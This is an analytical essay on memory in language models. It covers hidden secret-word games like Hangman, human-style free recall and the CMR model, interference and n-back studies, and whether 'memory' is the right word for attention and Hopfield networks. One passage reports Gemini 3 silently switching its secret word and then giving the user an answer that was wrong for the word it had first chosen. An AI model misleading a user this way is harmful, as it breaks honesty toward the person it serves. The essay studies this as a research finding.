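| Only the public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| The conversation and all its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
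| The conversation and a short private note, rewritten after each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems helped little because they stored the wrong information. Mem0, for example, recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter "h" and had six lives, but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the public conversation.

In November 2025, the researchers asked Gemini 3 to host Hangman. The summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen GALAXY, and it displayed six blanks. The user asked whether there was an A. In Gemini's reasoning for the next turn, the secret word was JUNGLE, so it answered that there wasn't, although GALAXY has two. Nothing looked wrong to the user, because the answer fitted the six blanks.

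The models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B tended to deny every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several different words in Hangman. The results for GPT-OSS 120B were similar whether the researchers copied the conversation after two, six or eight turns, so they probably do not depend on the moment chosen.

### Does the theorem rule this out?

Baldelli and colleagues also claim to prove that no system limited to the public conversation can play such games properly. They describe such a system by the formula

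$$y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},x_t)$$

Here *x_t* is the user's latest message, *H_{t−1}* is everything both sides said before it, and *y_t* is the reply. The rule *π* gives the probability of each possible reply, which can depend only on the public conversation.

The theorem states that no such system can guarantee two things at once:

- *Hidden-state consistency*: for some fixed secret *s*, every reply is the one that the rules of the game require for *s*.
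- *Public underdetermination*: until the rules settle what the secret is, at least one other secret also fits the conversation.

The proof compares two secrets. Suppose the model has shown six blanks, so the secret could be "planet" or "puzzle", and the user asks whether there is an A. The model must put an A in the third blank if the secret is "planet" and say there is no A if it is "puzzle". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same probabilities for the reply, and these can't guarantee the right answer for both words.

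This argument is correct, but it doesn't prove the theorem as stated. It shows that the system must be wrong for at least one of the two secrets, whereas hidden-state consistency only requires the system to be right for *some* fixed secret.

A simple player meets both conditions using only the public conversation. It always plays as if the word were "planet", storing nothing between turns and working out the word again each time from the fact that it is playing Hangman. When the user guesses A, it shows an A in the third blank. "Search" would also fit, so the conversation doesn't yet determine the word. Every later reply is also correct for "planet", so the player keeps to one word, and it doesn't reveal that word before the guesses do.

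A player can vary its secret word from game to game without storing it. It could use a fixed rule that turns the exact wording of the opening exchange into a word of the right length. A language model's opening reply can vary between games, so the secret word could too. A user who didn't know the rule could not easily predict the word, and the player could reapply the rule at every turn because the opening exchange stays in the conversation.

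The proof excludes only a secret that can differ between two games with exactly the same public conversation. If a player draws a word at random and nothing it says depends on the draw, a system that uses only the conversation can't recover that word later. This limit covers the way people normally play, but it is much narrower than the claim that such a system can't stick to any secret.

The paper comes close to this point in an appendix, which notes that a model would arrive at a single secret if it always chose the most likely token from a fixed prompt. This wouldn't be enough to guarantee consistency, because the prompt grows with each guess, and a model that chose again from the longer prompt might pick a different word. To stay consistent, the model has to derive the word from the opening exchange alone and use the later turns only to work out what to show.

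In one respect, a transformer is well suited to retaining a word. The causal mask prevents later guesses from changing the states at the opening turn, so if those states represent "planet", they will represent it for the whole game. Later positions could then read the word from the cache instead of deriving it again. If the word formed only in the top layers, only the top layers at later positions could read it, which might make it harder to use. Retaining the word this way is consistent with the theorem, because the cached states depend only on the public text.

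The low scores are therefore evidence of how these particular models behave, but they don't confirm that the architecture makes consistency impossible. The tests also gave the models little help in deriving the same word twice. The earlier reasoning was deleted, so a model had to reason again at each turn, and the program picked its tokens with some randomness. The switch from GALAXY to JUNGLE is what one would expect if a model chose again with the user's guess now in its context.

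The forked conversation can't distinguish a model that stores its word from one that derives the same word each time, since both would pass. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need two games with identical public text in which the model had chosen different words. Only a model with some private state could stay consistent in both.

### Why keeping the hidden reasoning helps

A model's hidden reasoning can provide that private state. When a reasoning model selects GALAXY, it writes the word as ordinary tokens that the user doesn't see. Chat software usually deletes these tokens before the next turn. If the software keeps them, GALAXY is still in the model's context when the user asks about A, and the model can look it up the same way it looks up the plumber's name in the letter.

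This also removes the conflict in the proof. The model now receives different inputs in two games with the same public conversation but different secrets, so it can reply differently. This works even if the program picks the word at random in the first turn, because the word then becomes part of the text and stays the same.

So the secret is hidden from the user but is still in the model's text. The success of these systems is evidence for ordinary in-context recall, but it doesn't show whether a model can retain a word it has never written. The short private note works for the same reason, and was typically under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning.

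A model can still fail these games when the secret is in its context. Qwen3 32B passed only 16% of the illness games with its reasoning kept in context, compared with 94% of the Hangman games. In the illness game it tended to name the illness publicly, which counts as a failure even if the model is consistent. Scores also vary from run to run. GPT-OSS 120B passed 82% of the Hangman games with its reasoning kept in the main experiment, but at least 94% when the researchers repeated the test for different numbers of turns.

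An experimenter could combine the Hangman test with the method from *MEMENTO*. The model would choose a word in its hidden reasoning and write its first reply. The software would then delete the reasoning but keep the cached entries for the reply. In a second version, the software would recompute those entries from the public text. If the model kept the same word only in the first version, it would be retaining a random choice that appeared nowhere in its remaining text. The passcode results suggest that the reply's entries would carry some trace of the word. But reading the passcode took a specially trained probe, and the model itself might not be able to read the word well enough to play.

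## Does recall in language models behave like human memory?

People who memorize a list of words forget some, confuse others and recall the rest in a fairly predictable order. Psychologists use these patterns to study how human memory works, because different mechanisms tend to produce different mistakes. Researchers now run similar tests on language models. A model that made the same mistakes as people might be recalling things in a similar way, or it might have learned the pattern from human writing.

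### The order in which people recall a list

In *free recall*, participants study a list of words one at a time and then recall them in any order they like. Their recall still shows two regularities:

- *Temporal contiguity*: after recalling one word, people tend to recall another that was near it in the list.
- *Forward asymmetry*: they move forwards through the list more often than backwards.

Suppose the list is "tap, lamp, brick, rope, spoon" and someone has just recalled "brick". The next word they recall is most likely to be "rope"; the next most likely are "lamp", "spoon" and "tap", in descending order of probability. Psychologists describe this with the *conditional response probability*, the probability that the next word recalled is at a given *lag*, or distance in the list, from the previous one. Here "rope" has a lag of +1 and "lamp" a lag of −1.

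Contiguity is often treated as a mark of episodic memory. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) cite research linking one form of amnesia to difficulty recovering the context of an event.

### A context that drifts

The *contextual maintenance and retrieval* model, or CMR, is an influential explanation of both regularities. It assumes that people carry a slowly changing *temporal context*, a blend of whatever they have recently encountered, and that they associate each word with the context in which it appeared. The context changes according to

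$$\mathbf{t}_i=\rho\,\mathbf{t}_{i-1}+\beta\,\mathbf{t}_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here **t***ᵢ* is the context after word *i*, and **t***ᵢ*ᴵᴺ is what that word contributes. The number *β* sets how fast the context drifts, and *ρ* keeps the length of the vector at 1.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) explains the model with a list of five words whose vectors are at right angles to each other. If *β* is 0.6, *ρ* is 0.8. After the first word, "tap", the context is 0.6 × "tap" plus 0.8 × the starting context. After the second word, "lamp", it is 0.6 × "lamp" plus 0.48 × "tap" plus 0.64 × the starting context. Each new word reduces the weight of every older item by a fifth.

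Recall works in four steps:

1. During study, the model stores each word with the context just before it. It stores "brick" with the context that followed "lamp".
2. When someone recalls "brick", the model retrieves a mixture of the vector for "brick" and the context stored with it. A number *γ* between 0 and 1 sets the share of the stored context.
3. This mixture updates the current context, using the same equation but possibly a different *β*.
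4. The model compares the updated context with the one stored with each word. The better the match, the more likely it is to recall that word next.

Suppose *γ* is 0.8 and the retrieved mixture replaces the current context completely. The table leaves out "brick", which the person has already recalled.

| Word | Lag | Match with "brick" itself (weight 0.2) | Match with the context before "brick" (weight 0.8) | Score |
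|---|---|---|---|---|
| tap | −2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| lamp | −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| rope | +1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| spoon | +2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

This gives the human order. The fourth column produces contiguity because the context changes slowly, so neighbouring words have similar contexts. The third column produces the forward asymmetry because "brick" becomes part of the context only after it appears, so only later words have it in their stored contexts.

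The same model can also recall a list in exactly its original order. It does this when *β* is 1 during both study and recall and *γ* is 0, because the context then contains only the latest word. Lowering both values of *β* to 0.7 makes the model skip words and sometimes return to earlier ones, much as people do.

### The same steps in an induction head

Li and colleagues argue that CMR works much like an induction head. Its closest match is the position-based version that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2.

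| Step | CMR | Position-based induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Brick" comes up again | Retrieves the context stored with "brick" | An earlier head retrieves the position of the first "brick" |
| Move forwards | Adds "brick" to that context | The induction head adds one to that position |
| Find the next word | Recalls the word whose stored context matches | Attends to the matching position and copies "rope" |

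CMR's storage step is mathematically identical to linear attention because it adds each pairing of a word and a context to a single matrix. It matches ordinary attention less closely, since ordinary attention keeps separate entries and uses a softmax. CMR also builds its context one word at a time, whereas GPT-2 has a ready-made vector for each position.

This mapping shows that two theories can take the same form, but it doesn't establish what any trained model does. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues first traced through the weights used the other method, which records the preceding token in the key. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

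### Gradual scores and sharp outputs

To compare real attention heads with CMR, Li and colleagues gave 12 models a list of 100 common words in random order, followed by the same list again. For each head, they took the attention score between a word's second occurrence and the words within five places of its first, and averaged these scores at each lag. They then looked for the CMR settings that best reproduced the resulting curve. Their measure of the remaining error is the *CMR distance*:

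$$d_{\text{CMR}}=\min_{q}\frac{1}{N_{\text{lag}}}\sum_{\text{lag}}\frac{(q_{\text{lag}}-\tilde\alpha_{\text{lag}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\alpha_{\text{lag}})}$$

Here *α̃* is the head's average score at each lag, *q* is the curve that CMR predicts, and *N* is the number of lags. Dividing by the variance gives errors less weight where the head's scores vary a lot.

Heads that behaved like induction heads tended to have small distances. For the top 20 induction heads, the average was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. Heads with a distance below 0.5 were most common in the middle and later layers. The best-fitting heads had *β* values in the same range as those fitted to human recall.

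A good fit to CMR is limited evidence that a head's recall resembles human memory. CMR also closely fitted a duplicate-token head in GPT-2, a type not normally considered an induction head, whose scores peaked at lag 0, on the repeated word itself. Fitting better than a bell curve is also weak support for CMR, because many mechanisms could produce a peak with uneven sides, and Li and colleagues didn't compare CMR with any of them.

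They also fitted the scores before the softmax, which look more human than the head's actual behaviour. Suppose a head has only three words to score, and gives "rope" 6, "lamp" 4 and "spoon" 3. These scores fall fairly gently, but the softmax would turn them into weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. The GPT-2 head with the highest induction score gave higher scores to words near the match, but it put most of its attention on the one word right after the match.

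The models' outputs are even more sharply peaked. Bajaj and colleagues gave eight models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word at index 250, and recorded the probability of each listed word coming next. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out associations between particular words. Human-like recall would produce a peak in probability that falls gradually on both sides. For five of the models, the probabilities instead peaked at lag +1, the word right after the repeated word's first appearance, and were almost flat elsewhere, apart from a slight rise near the end of the list in some models. This looks more like *serial recall*, in which people reproduce a list in order.

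The other three models behaved differently. The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly the same probability to every word, with at most a slight rise at lag +1. The base version of Mistral 7B, which had no further training to follow instructions, mostly repeated the word it had just been given.

The researchers then disabled the heads with the highest induction scores. As a control, they disabled randomly chosen heads from outside the top 300. These are the probabilities at lag +1 for the three instruction-trained models that had a clear peak:

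| Model | One random head disabled | 100 induction heads disabled | 100 random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |

Removing induction heads weakened the peak, while removing randomly chosen other heads strengthened it. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of those other heads normally work against copying the next word. The main exception was the base version of Gemma, where both removals lowered the probability, from 7.1% to 0.2% without the induction heads and to 0.5% without the random ones.

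These probabilities are low partly because the prompt didn't require the model to reproduce the list. In a second test, the prompt alternated lists of 14 letters with copies of them, and the model had to copy the last list. The instruction-trained Llama, which had barely reacted to the repeated word, now gave the correct next letter 98% of the time. Disabling 50 induction heads lowered this to 28%, while disabling 50 random heads lowered it to 90%. So induction heads contribute to ordered recall, but how strongly a model shows such recall depends on the task in the prompt.

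This also limits the comparison with people. Experimenters tell people to recall the words in any order, but neither study gave a model that instruction and recorded the order of its answers. Li and colleagues measured attention, and Bajaj and colleagues measured predictions after a single repeated word. A model given the human task might produce a more human-like curve, or it might just recite the list.

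Li and colleagues also tested whether CMR-like heads matter in ordinary text. When they disabled the 10% of heads with the smallest CMR distances, most models benefited less from additional context than when they disabled the same number of random heads. But they acknowledge that this effect may have nothing to do with the heads' human-like curves, because many of these heads are also induction heads.

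### Telling similar episodes apart

People can usually keep similar events separate, such as two meetings with the same plumber. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a simple version of this problem built from random tokens. Each of five "episodes" had a unique first token, a second token that all five shared, and a unique third token. About 200 random tokens separated consecutive episodes. If one episode was X A M, the prompt ended with X A and the model had to predict M.

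The four transformers, from the same families as before, gave the correct token the highest probability in most positions. RecurrentGemma, which combines recurrent layers with attention over a limited window, did the same. Two purely recurrent models, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, did worse, particularly on episodes near the end. Tokens from the wrong episodes also had small peaks in probability, so the shared token A caused some confusion.

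Bajaj and colleagues describe this as separating episodes by temporal context, but a model can solve the task without information about when something happened. The pair X A occurs only once before the end of the prompt, so an induction circuit like the one D'Angelo and colleagues described can find M, because it gives more weight to two matching tokens than to one. A better test of temporal context would use identical cues for both episodes and ask for the earlier or the later one.

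Serial recall does not require attention. In a related test with one repeated token, all seven models, including those without attention, favoured the tokens that had followed it before. Disabling the 5% of Mamba's internal channels that contributed most to this effect reduced it by 98%, while disabling random channels reduced it by 6%. The models favoured different parts of the prompt, but these differences didn't correspond to the type of architecture.

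### When old and new information compete

Psychologists have long debated whether people forget because memories fade or because other memories interfere. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model received ten facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some filler, then a question about one of the people. When the filler only repeated "Humpty Dumpty", recall fell slowly as the filler got longer. Ten new facts about the same people's jobs reduced recall much more, even though having a job doesn't contradict owning a guitar. Interference is also the main cause of forgetting in many studies of people.

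Interference can work in two directions. Suppose a series of letters names Ilse as the plumber, then Vera, then Omar. *Proactive interference* occurs when the earlier names make it harder to recall Omar, and *retroactive interference* occurs when the later names make it harder to recall Ilse.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) measured proactive interference in models with between 0.6 billion and over 600 billion parameters. Each doubling of the interference lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, and the decline showed no sign of levelling off. The paper interprets this as a limit on working memory that closely parallels the human one.

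The parallel with human memory looks weaker when models are tested on recalling both the first and the latest value in a series. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) gave 39 models a long series of entries for 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque", with 3 to 300 values per category. The models then had to give either the first value or the latest one, using the same entries in both cases.

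| Values per category | Accuracy on the first value | Accuracy on the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

Across the whole range, every model recalled the first value better than the latest. In people, new associations usually disrupt old ones more than old ones disrupt new ones, although this depends on the task. A model's recall of first values was also only weakly related to its recall of latest values. OpenAI's o1 recalled every first value at the highest level, but ranked 35th of the 39 models on the latest value. Larger models did better on first values, but size made little difference on latest ones.

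Some of the scores may reflect something other than interference. With 300 values per category, the input has 13,800 entries, too many to fit in the smallest context window among the models Chattaraj and Raj describe, which is 8,000 tokens. One small Llama model scored 0% at the easiest level and 76% at the hardest, which is hard to explain by interference. Chattaraj and Raj also compared the models with earlier findings about people rather than testing people on the same lists.

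Their explanation for the failures on first values doesn't fit a transformer well either. It borrows the idea that new information overwrites a memory that hasn't yet stabilized. But a transformer's cache still holds the first value unchanged, so any failure to recall it must arise when the model selects or uses the information. Overwriting better describes what happens in a recurrent state.

The models' errors support this. Wrong answers were usually other values from the same category, and fewer than 1% of errors were values that appeared nowhere in the input. In about half the failures on first values, though, the model gave no value.

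Models can also recall much better than people. No one could plausibly hear 13,800 entries once and then give the first value for all 46 categories, as o1 did. GPT-2 also did better than people on a repeated passage. Both models and people suffer from interference, but models can retain much more before it becomes serious.

### Finding the right letter and misreading it

The *n-back* task shows where interference arises inside a model. People see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. They do worse as *n* increases and are especially likely to make mistakes on *lures*, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong distance. In 2-back, the second T in "T R K T" is a lure because it matches the letter three places back.

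In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) found the same pattern in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. In 2-back, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of neighbouring lures but only 4% of other non-matching letters. Gong measured overall performance with *d′*, which is zero at chance and rises as a model better distinguishes matches from non-matches. The median *d′* fell from 2.57 for 1-back to 0.52 for 6-back.

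All the letters are still in the model's context, so it can't have lost them. Gong tested two explanations:

- The *precision* account: attention is too spread out to select the right position.
- The *interference* account: attention finds the right position, but information about other letters distorts the decision.

When models missed a real match in 2-back, their most important attention heads had attended to the wrong place only 16% of the time. On lures, the heads usually attended to the lure. But in 95% of the cases where the model wrongly answered "match", a simple classifier could still detect from the model's internal vectors that the matching letter was in the wrong place.

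Gong then changed the models directly. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised *d′* by only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters occupied the other positions raised *d′* by 0.60, with gains in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *n*. Removing an equally large random part of the vectors did not help.

The second intervention, removing the competing letters, had an advantage because the experimenter had to know the right position to spare it. It would also help a model with imprecise attention, since the model would have fewer letters to read by mistake. The main evidence for interference is therefore how little sharpening helped and where the heads attended during misses.

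Xiong and colleagues, whose work Gong builds on, also found that the models' representations of letters overlapped and that their errors were biased towards recent letters. This resembles human memory more closely than similar scores would, because some theories of human working memory also hold that items remain available but compete when someone tries to use them. Gong points out, though, that behaviour alone can't show whether a person has found the wrong item or misused the right one. Researchers have located the step where these models fail, but they don't have equally direct evidence that people fail at the same step.

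### Mechanism, text or position?

Any resemblance between recall in language models and human memory could arise because models and people use similar mechanisms. It could also come from the training text or from the way the model encodes position.

In Janik's tests, GPT-J showed several human-like patterns besides interference. It recalled facts at the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle, which psychologists call *primacy* and *recency* effects. It recalled "Paul has a guitar" better if the text added that Paul played it in a garage band, even though the question didn't mention the band. Repeating the list also improved recall more when the repetition came after a gap. Janik favours the training text as the explanation, proposing that people write in ways that suit their memories and that models learn these patterns from what people have written.

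His evidence is mostly against position encoding as the cause of the recency effect. Many models use *rotary* position codes, which make nearby tokens more similar than distant ones and so might favour recent facts automatically. But the smallest Pythia model had no recency effect, although it used the same kind of code as larger models that did. GPT-J's recall also improved at first as the filler between the list and the question got longer, whereas an automatic preference for nearby tokens would have made it worse.

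These results suggest that models learn the recency effect, but they don't suggest that models learn it from patterns that human memory leaves in writing. Janik didn't check whether the training text contains such patterns. He also accepts that interference may come from the architecture, because attention works by similarity and two facts about Paul are similar.

Gong trained small transformers only on the n-back task, not on human text. One-layer models still did worse as *n* increased, so human text isn't necessary for that pattern. Two-layer models with a suitable position code showed no decline, so the transformer design doesn't make it inevitable. But two-layer models with no position code, or with one that only favours nearer tokens, did badly at every *n*. Large models trained on text still show the decline, although a two-layer model can avoid it.

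It is hard to tell whether contiguity in a transformer comes from its position encoding or from a mechanism it shares with human memory. CMR's drifting context is a kind of position code in which neighbouring moments have similar vectors. If a transformer's position code has the same property, a head that attends by position will give neighbouring words similar scores. This would explain the smooth curves that Li and colleagues found, even if the model has nothing like a human's temporal context.

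Janik thought the ideal test would be an equally capable model with a different architecture, which didn't exist in 2023. The recurrent models in *Beyond Semantics* come closer, and they also favour the next item, so attention isn't required for the effect. But they too were trained on human text, which could still be responsible.

A better experiment would change the text and the architecture separately. Researchers could train small models on artificial sequences with one of two patterns:

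- Forward repeats, as in A B … A B, where a repeated token comes before the same token as last time.
- Mirrored repeats, as in A B … B A, where a repeated token comes before the one that preceded it last time.

Researchers would train recurrent models and transformers with different position encodings on each kind of training data. They would then repeat one item from a new list and measure which item each model predicted next.

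| Source of the forward bias | Result after training on mirrored repeats | Result of changing the position code |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the text | The bias turns backwards | Little change |
| Position encoding | The bias stays forwards | The bias changes |
| A CMR-like mechanism | The bias weakens or disappears but doesn't turn backwards | Little change if the model still has a drifting context |

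The last row follows from the worked example. When *γ* is 1, "lamp" and "rope" both score 0.80, and at any lower value "rope" scores higher. No setting of *γ* makes "lamp" more likely than "rope", so a model that learned to recall backwards would not be working like CMR.

The same approach could test the primacy and recency effects. Researchers would train one model on ordinary documents and another on documents with their sentences shuffled, so that the beginning and end no longer had a special role. If Janik is right, the second model should recall the middle of a list about as well as the ends.

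## Does calling it memory explain more than describing the lookup?

Nothing in the account of how an induction head copies "Brandt" from the letter requires the word "memory". A sceptic can turn this into an argument:

1. The lookup description predicts the model's output.
2. If one description of a process predicts its output, a second description of the same process explains nothing further.
3. Therefore, calling the process memory explains nothing further.

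The first premise is true of the full calculation. Anyone with the weights, the text and enough time could compute the probability of each next token. But researchers explain recall by describing circuits, which simplify that calculation. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", so even that detailed account doesn't fully predict the output.

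The second premise is more plausible for circuits than for the full calculation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that a complete mathematical description of a model would not by itself explain what the model does in a specific context. An explanation has to identify the parts that cause the behaviour and show how they interact. So the argument needs a description that is complete and also explains the behaviour, and nobody has one for a large model.

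### Two explanations of one answer

Researchers might one day have such a description. Even then, the conclusion wouldn't follow automatically. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that mental explanations of language models are superfluous. They set two conditions that such an argument must meet:

- *Competition*: accepting the non-mental explanation means rejecting the mental one.
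- *Better explanation*: the non-mental explanation is the better of the two, for example because it assumes fewer things.

It is hard to show that the memory explanation competes with the lookup explanation. Most people accept that a woman's answer can be explained both by what she remembered and by her neurons. A sceptic who thinks that explaining a model's answer by its vectors rules out memory has to say why explaining a person's answer by her neurons doesn't.

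Some philosophers do think that mental and neural explanations of human action compete. They argue that if the neurons are enough to cause an action, the mental state plays no part in causing it. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that, on this view, wanting something would never cause anyone to reach for it. A sceptic can accept that consequence, but then the argument counts against human recall as much as a model's.

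Some explanations do compete with memory. If a model guessed "Ilse Brandt" from its weights, it didn't recall the name from the letter. Grzankowski and colleagues think explanations also compete when a model describes conscious experience. Models train on text full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains why models produce such descriptions without having the experiences. The same reasoning would apply if a model wrote that it vividly remembered reading the letter. It doesn't apply to the claim that the model retained the plumber's name, because something has to carry the name from the letter to the answer.

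On the second condition, Grzankowski and colleagues object that explanations such as "it's just matrix multiplication" fit any output, so they don't predict which one the model will produce. Millière and Buckner (2026) make a related point in *The Philosophy of Language Models* about what they call the *redescription fallacy*. They argue that it is a mistake to infer from a model's training in next-token prediction that it only predicts tokens, because this confuses the model's training goal with a full account of how it works.

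These objections have little force against a good lookup description. Olsson and colleagues predicted from their account of induction heads that one-layer models would use earlier text better if their keys included the preceding token, and the prediction held. They also disabled heads in trained models, the kind of intervention Millière and Buckner recommend. The general argument against "memory" therefore fails, but the sceptic can still ask what the word adds to such a good lookup description.

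### Where the word came from

Engineers used the word "memory" for neural networks long before transformers. LSTM stands for "long short-term memory", and researchers call its storage units *memory cells*. In the mid-2010s, researchers built networks with a separate store. The neural Turing machine learned to write to its store and read from it, and *memory networks* looked up stored sentences to answer questions. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) traces the view of attention as a key-value store to this work.

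The phrase "memory keys and values", from Vaswani and colleagues' 2017 paper, has a narrower meaning than its later use suggests. The original transformer translated sentences with two networks, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. The phrase describes one kind of attention layer, in which the decoder uses keys and values from the encoder's output. When Vaswani and colleagues describe how a network attends to its own text, they mention keys, values and queries but not memory. Most current chatbots have only a decoder, so they lack the encoder whose output the phrase referred to.

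*Neural Machine Translation with Key-Value Memory-Augmented Attention* (2018) gave its translation model a "key-memory" and a "value-memory". The value-memory held the source sentence and never changed, but the model updated the key-memory as it translated, to track which parts of the sentence it had already attended to. A transformer adds new entries to its cache but doesn't revise old ones based on how it has used them.

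*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) traces key-value storage to Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory, which adds up the products of keys and values in one matrix, as linear attention does. The psychologist Ray Pike later used Kohonen's model to explain findings about human memory. So researchers used this equation as a theory of memory decades before anyone used it to generate text.

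A name can have a respectable history and still be inaccurate. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that researchers name parts of their programs after the abilities they hope to produce, then treat the names as evidence that they succeeded. He suggested that a programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands.

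The key-value cache passes part of this test. If engineers had called it G0034, they would still know that it holds separate entries for each token, that later computation reads them, and that deleting some of them changes the output. But they would have no reason to think that its contents fade, become more stable with time, or represent the past as past. Anyone who makes those claims needs evidence beyond the name. The same applies to claims that rest on "attention" and "recall", which are also borrowed words.

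### Attention as a step of memory retrieval

The best formal argument for the word comes from *Hopfield networks*, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982 as a model of associative memory. Such a network stores patterns and can restore one from a damaged copy. In the classic version, each pattern is a list of entries that are either 1 or −1. If the rows of *X* are the stored patterns and *q* is the damaged copy, the network repeats the update

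$$q\leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(X^{T}Xq)$$

until *q* stops changing. Suppose it has stored only the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and receives (1, 1, −1, 1), where the last entry is wrong. The dot product of the two is 2, so the network multiplies the stored pattern by 2 and gets (2, 2, −2, −2). Taking the signs gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is correct.

The number of patterns that a classic network can store grows only in proportion to the number of entries in each pattern. *Modern* Hopfield networks can store far more, and a version for ordinary numbers uses the update

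$$q\leftarrow X^{T}\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Xq)$$

where *β* controls how strongly the network favours the best match. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) shows that this is transformer attention. To get the attention formula, one produces the stored patterns with the key matrix and *q* with the query matrix, sets *β* to one over the square root of *d_k*, and multiplies the result by the value matrix. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states the equivalence for a single head in which all those matrices leave their inputs unchanged.

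The equivalence covers only one update, though. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) describes a Hopfield network as updating repeatedly until it settles. An attention head instead updates once and passes on the result. An example can show the difference. The stored patterns are (1, 0) for Ilse and (0, 1) for Omar, *β* is 4, and the starting point is (0.7, 0.5), which is slightly closer to Ilse.

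| Updates so far | Share of Ilse | Share of Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Many | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The Hopfield network ends up with almost pure Ilse, while the attention head would output the mixture in the first row. The next layer of a transformer has its own matrices and compares different vectors, so it doesn't simply continue the process. The difference between the network and the head matters much less when the best match is clear. If *β* were 40, a single update would give Ilse more than 99.9%.

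### Keys and values in the brain

Similar mathematics may describe human memory. Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain also separates the information it uses to find a memory (the key) from the memory's content (the value). They compare keys to a book's index and values to its main text. Keys need to be easy to tell apart, while values need to preserve detail, so a system that can adjust them separately can do both jobs well. They suggest that the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, stores the keys and that the neocortex stores the values.

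They also write many models of memory in the same form. Each compares a query with the stored keys, adjusts the scores, and uses them to add up the values. The models differ in how they adjust the scores:

| Adjustment to the scores | Resulting model |
|---|---|
| None | Kohonen's correlation matrix memory, or linear attention |
| Softmax | Transformer attention |
| Cut-off at a threshold | Sparse distributed memory |
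| Rectified polynomial | Dense associative memory |

Sparse distributed memory and dense associative memory are older theories of how a network could store and retrieve patterns.

The proposal about the brain is plausible but far from established. Gershman and colleagues' simulations reproduce several findings about human memory, but other theories might reproduce them too, and they say how neurons could implement such a system is still an open question. The shared vocabulary is also weaker evidence than it looks. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Christina Nobre warned in 2024 that AI researchers borrow psychological terms to describe computers while brain scientists borrow computational terms to describe minds. If machine learning researchers took "memory" from psychology, and neuroscientists then took "key" and "value" from machine learning, the shared terms aren't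 independent support for either field.

### Does a shared equation make it the same kind of thing?

The key-value equation also fits things that few people would call remembering the context. Gershman and colleagues review a proof that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory. Its output for an input *x* is

$$y=xW_0+\sum_n (x\cdot x_n)\,e_n$$

Here *W*₀ holds the weights before training, the keys *xₙ* are the training inputs, and the values *eₙ* are the error signals that changed the weights. In this sense, the layer retains something of every training example. If sharing this equation were enough to count as memory, ordinary weights would qualify as well as the cache, and using the name in the letter would be the same kind of memory as knowing the capital of France.

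The same arithmetic also supports descriptions that don't involve memory, and we can't tell from the equation which description is right. Dhayalkar describes attention as *binding*, in which keys stand for roles such as "subject" and values stand for whatever fills them. He accepts that real models only approximate this, because their keys overlap and one head often does several jobs. *Memory for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mentions HyperMLP, a design that treats attention as a two-layer network that gets wider as the text gets longer. D'Angelo and colleagues' induction circuit takes something like a weighted vote.

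Grouping them may still be useful. Grzankowski and colleagues defend *lean* mental kinds. Their main example is belief, which they suggest could mean an internal state that represents something and plays the usual causal role, without the emotion or self-awareness that may come with human belief. A lean kind of memory might be what Gallistel and King describe, an internal state that carries information forward for later computation.

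An obvious objection is that a model has memory in this sense only because someone has defined the word to suit it. Grzankowski and colleagues reply, about belief, that a lean definition isn't arbitrary if it picks out a real type of state. One way to check is to see whether the things it groups together are alike in ways that the definition doesn't mention. That suggests four tests of the memory description:

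- Does it cover several mechanisms at once?
- Does it predict new behaviour?
- Does it guide interventions?
- Does it avoid false inferences?

### Copying a repeated name

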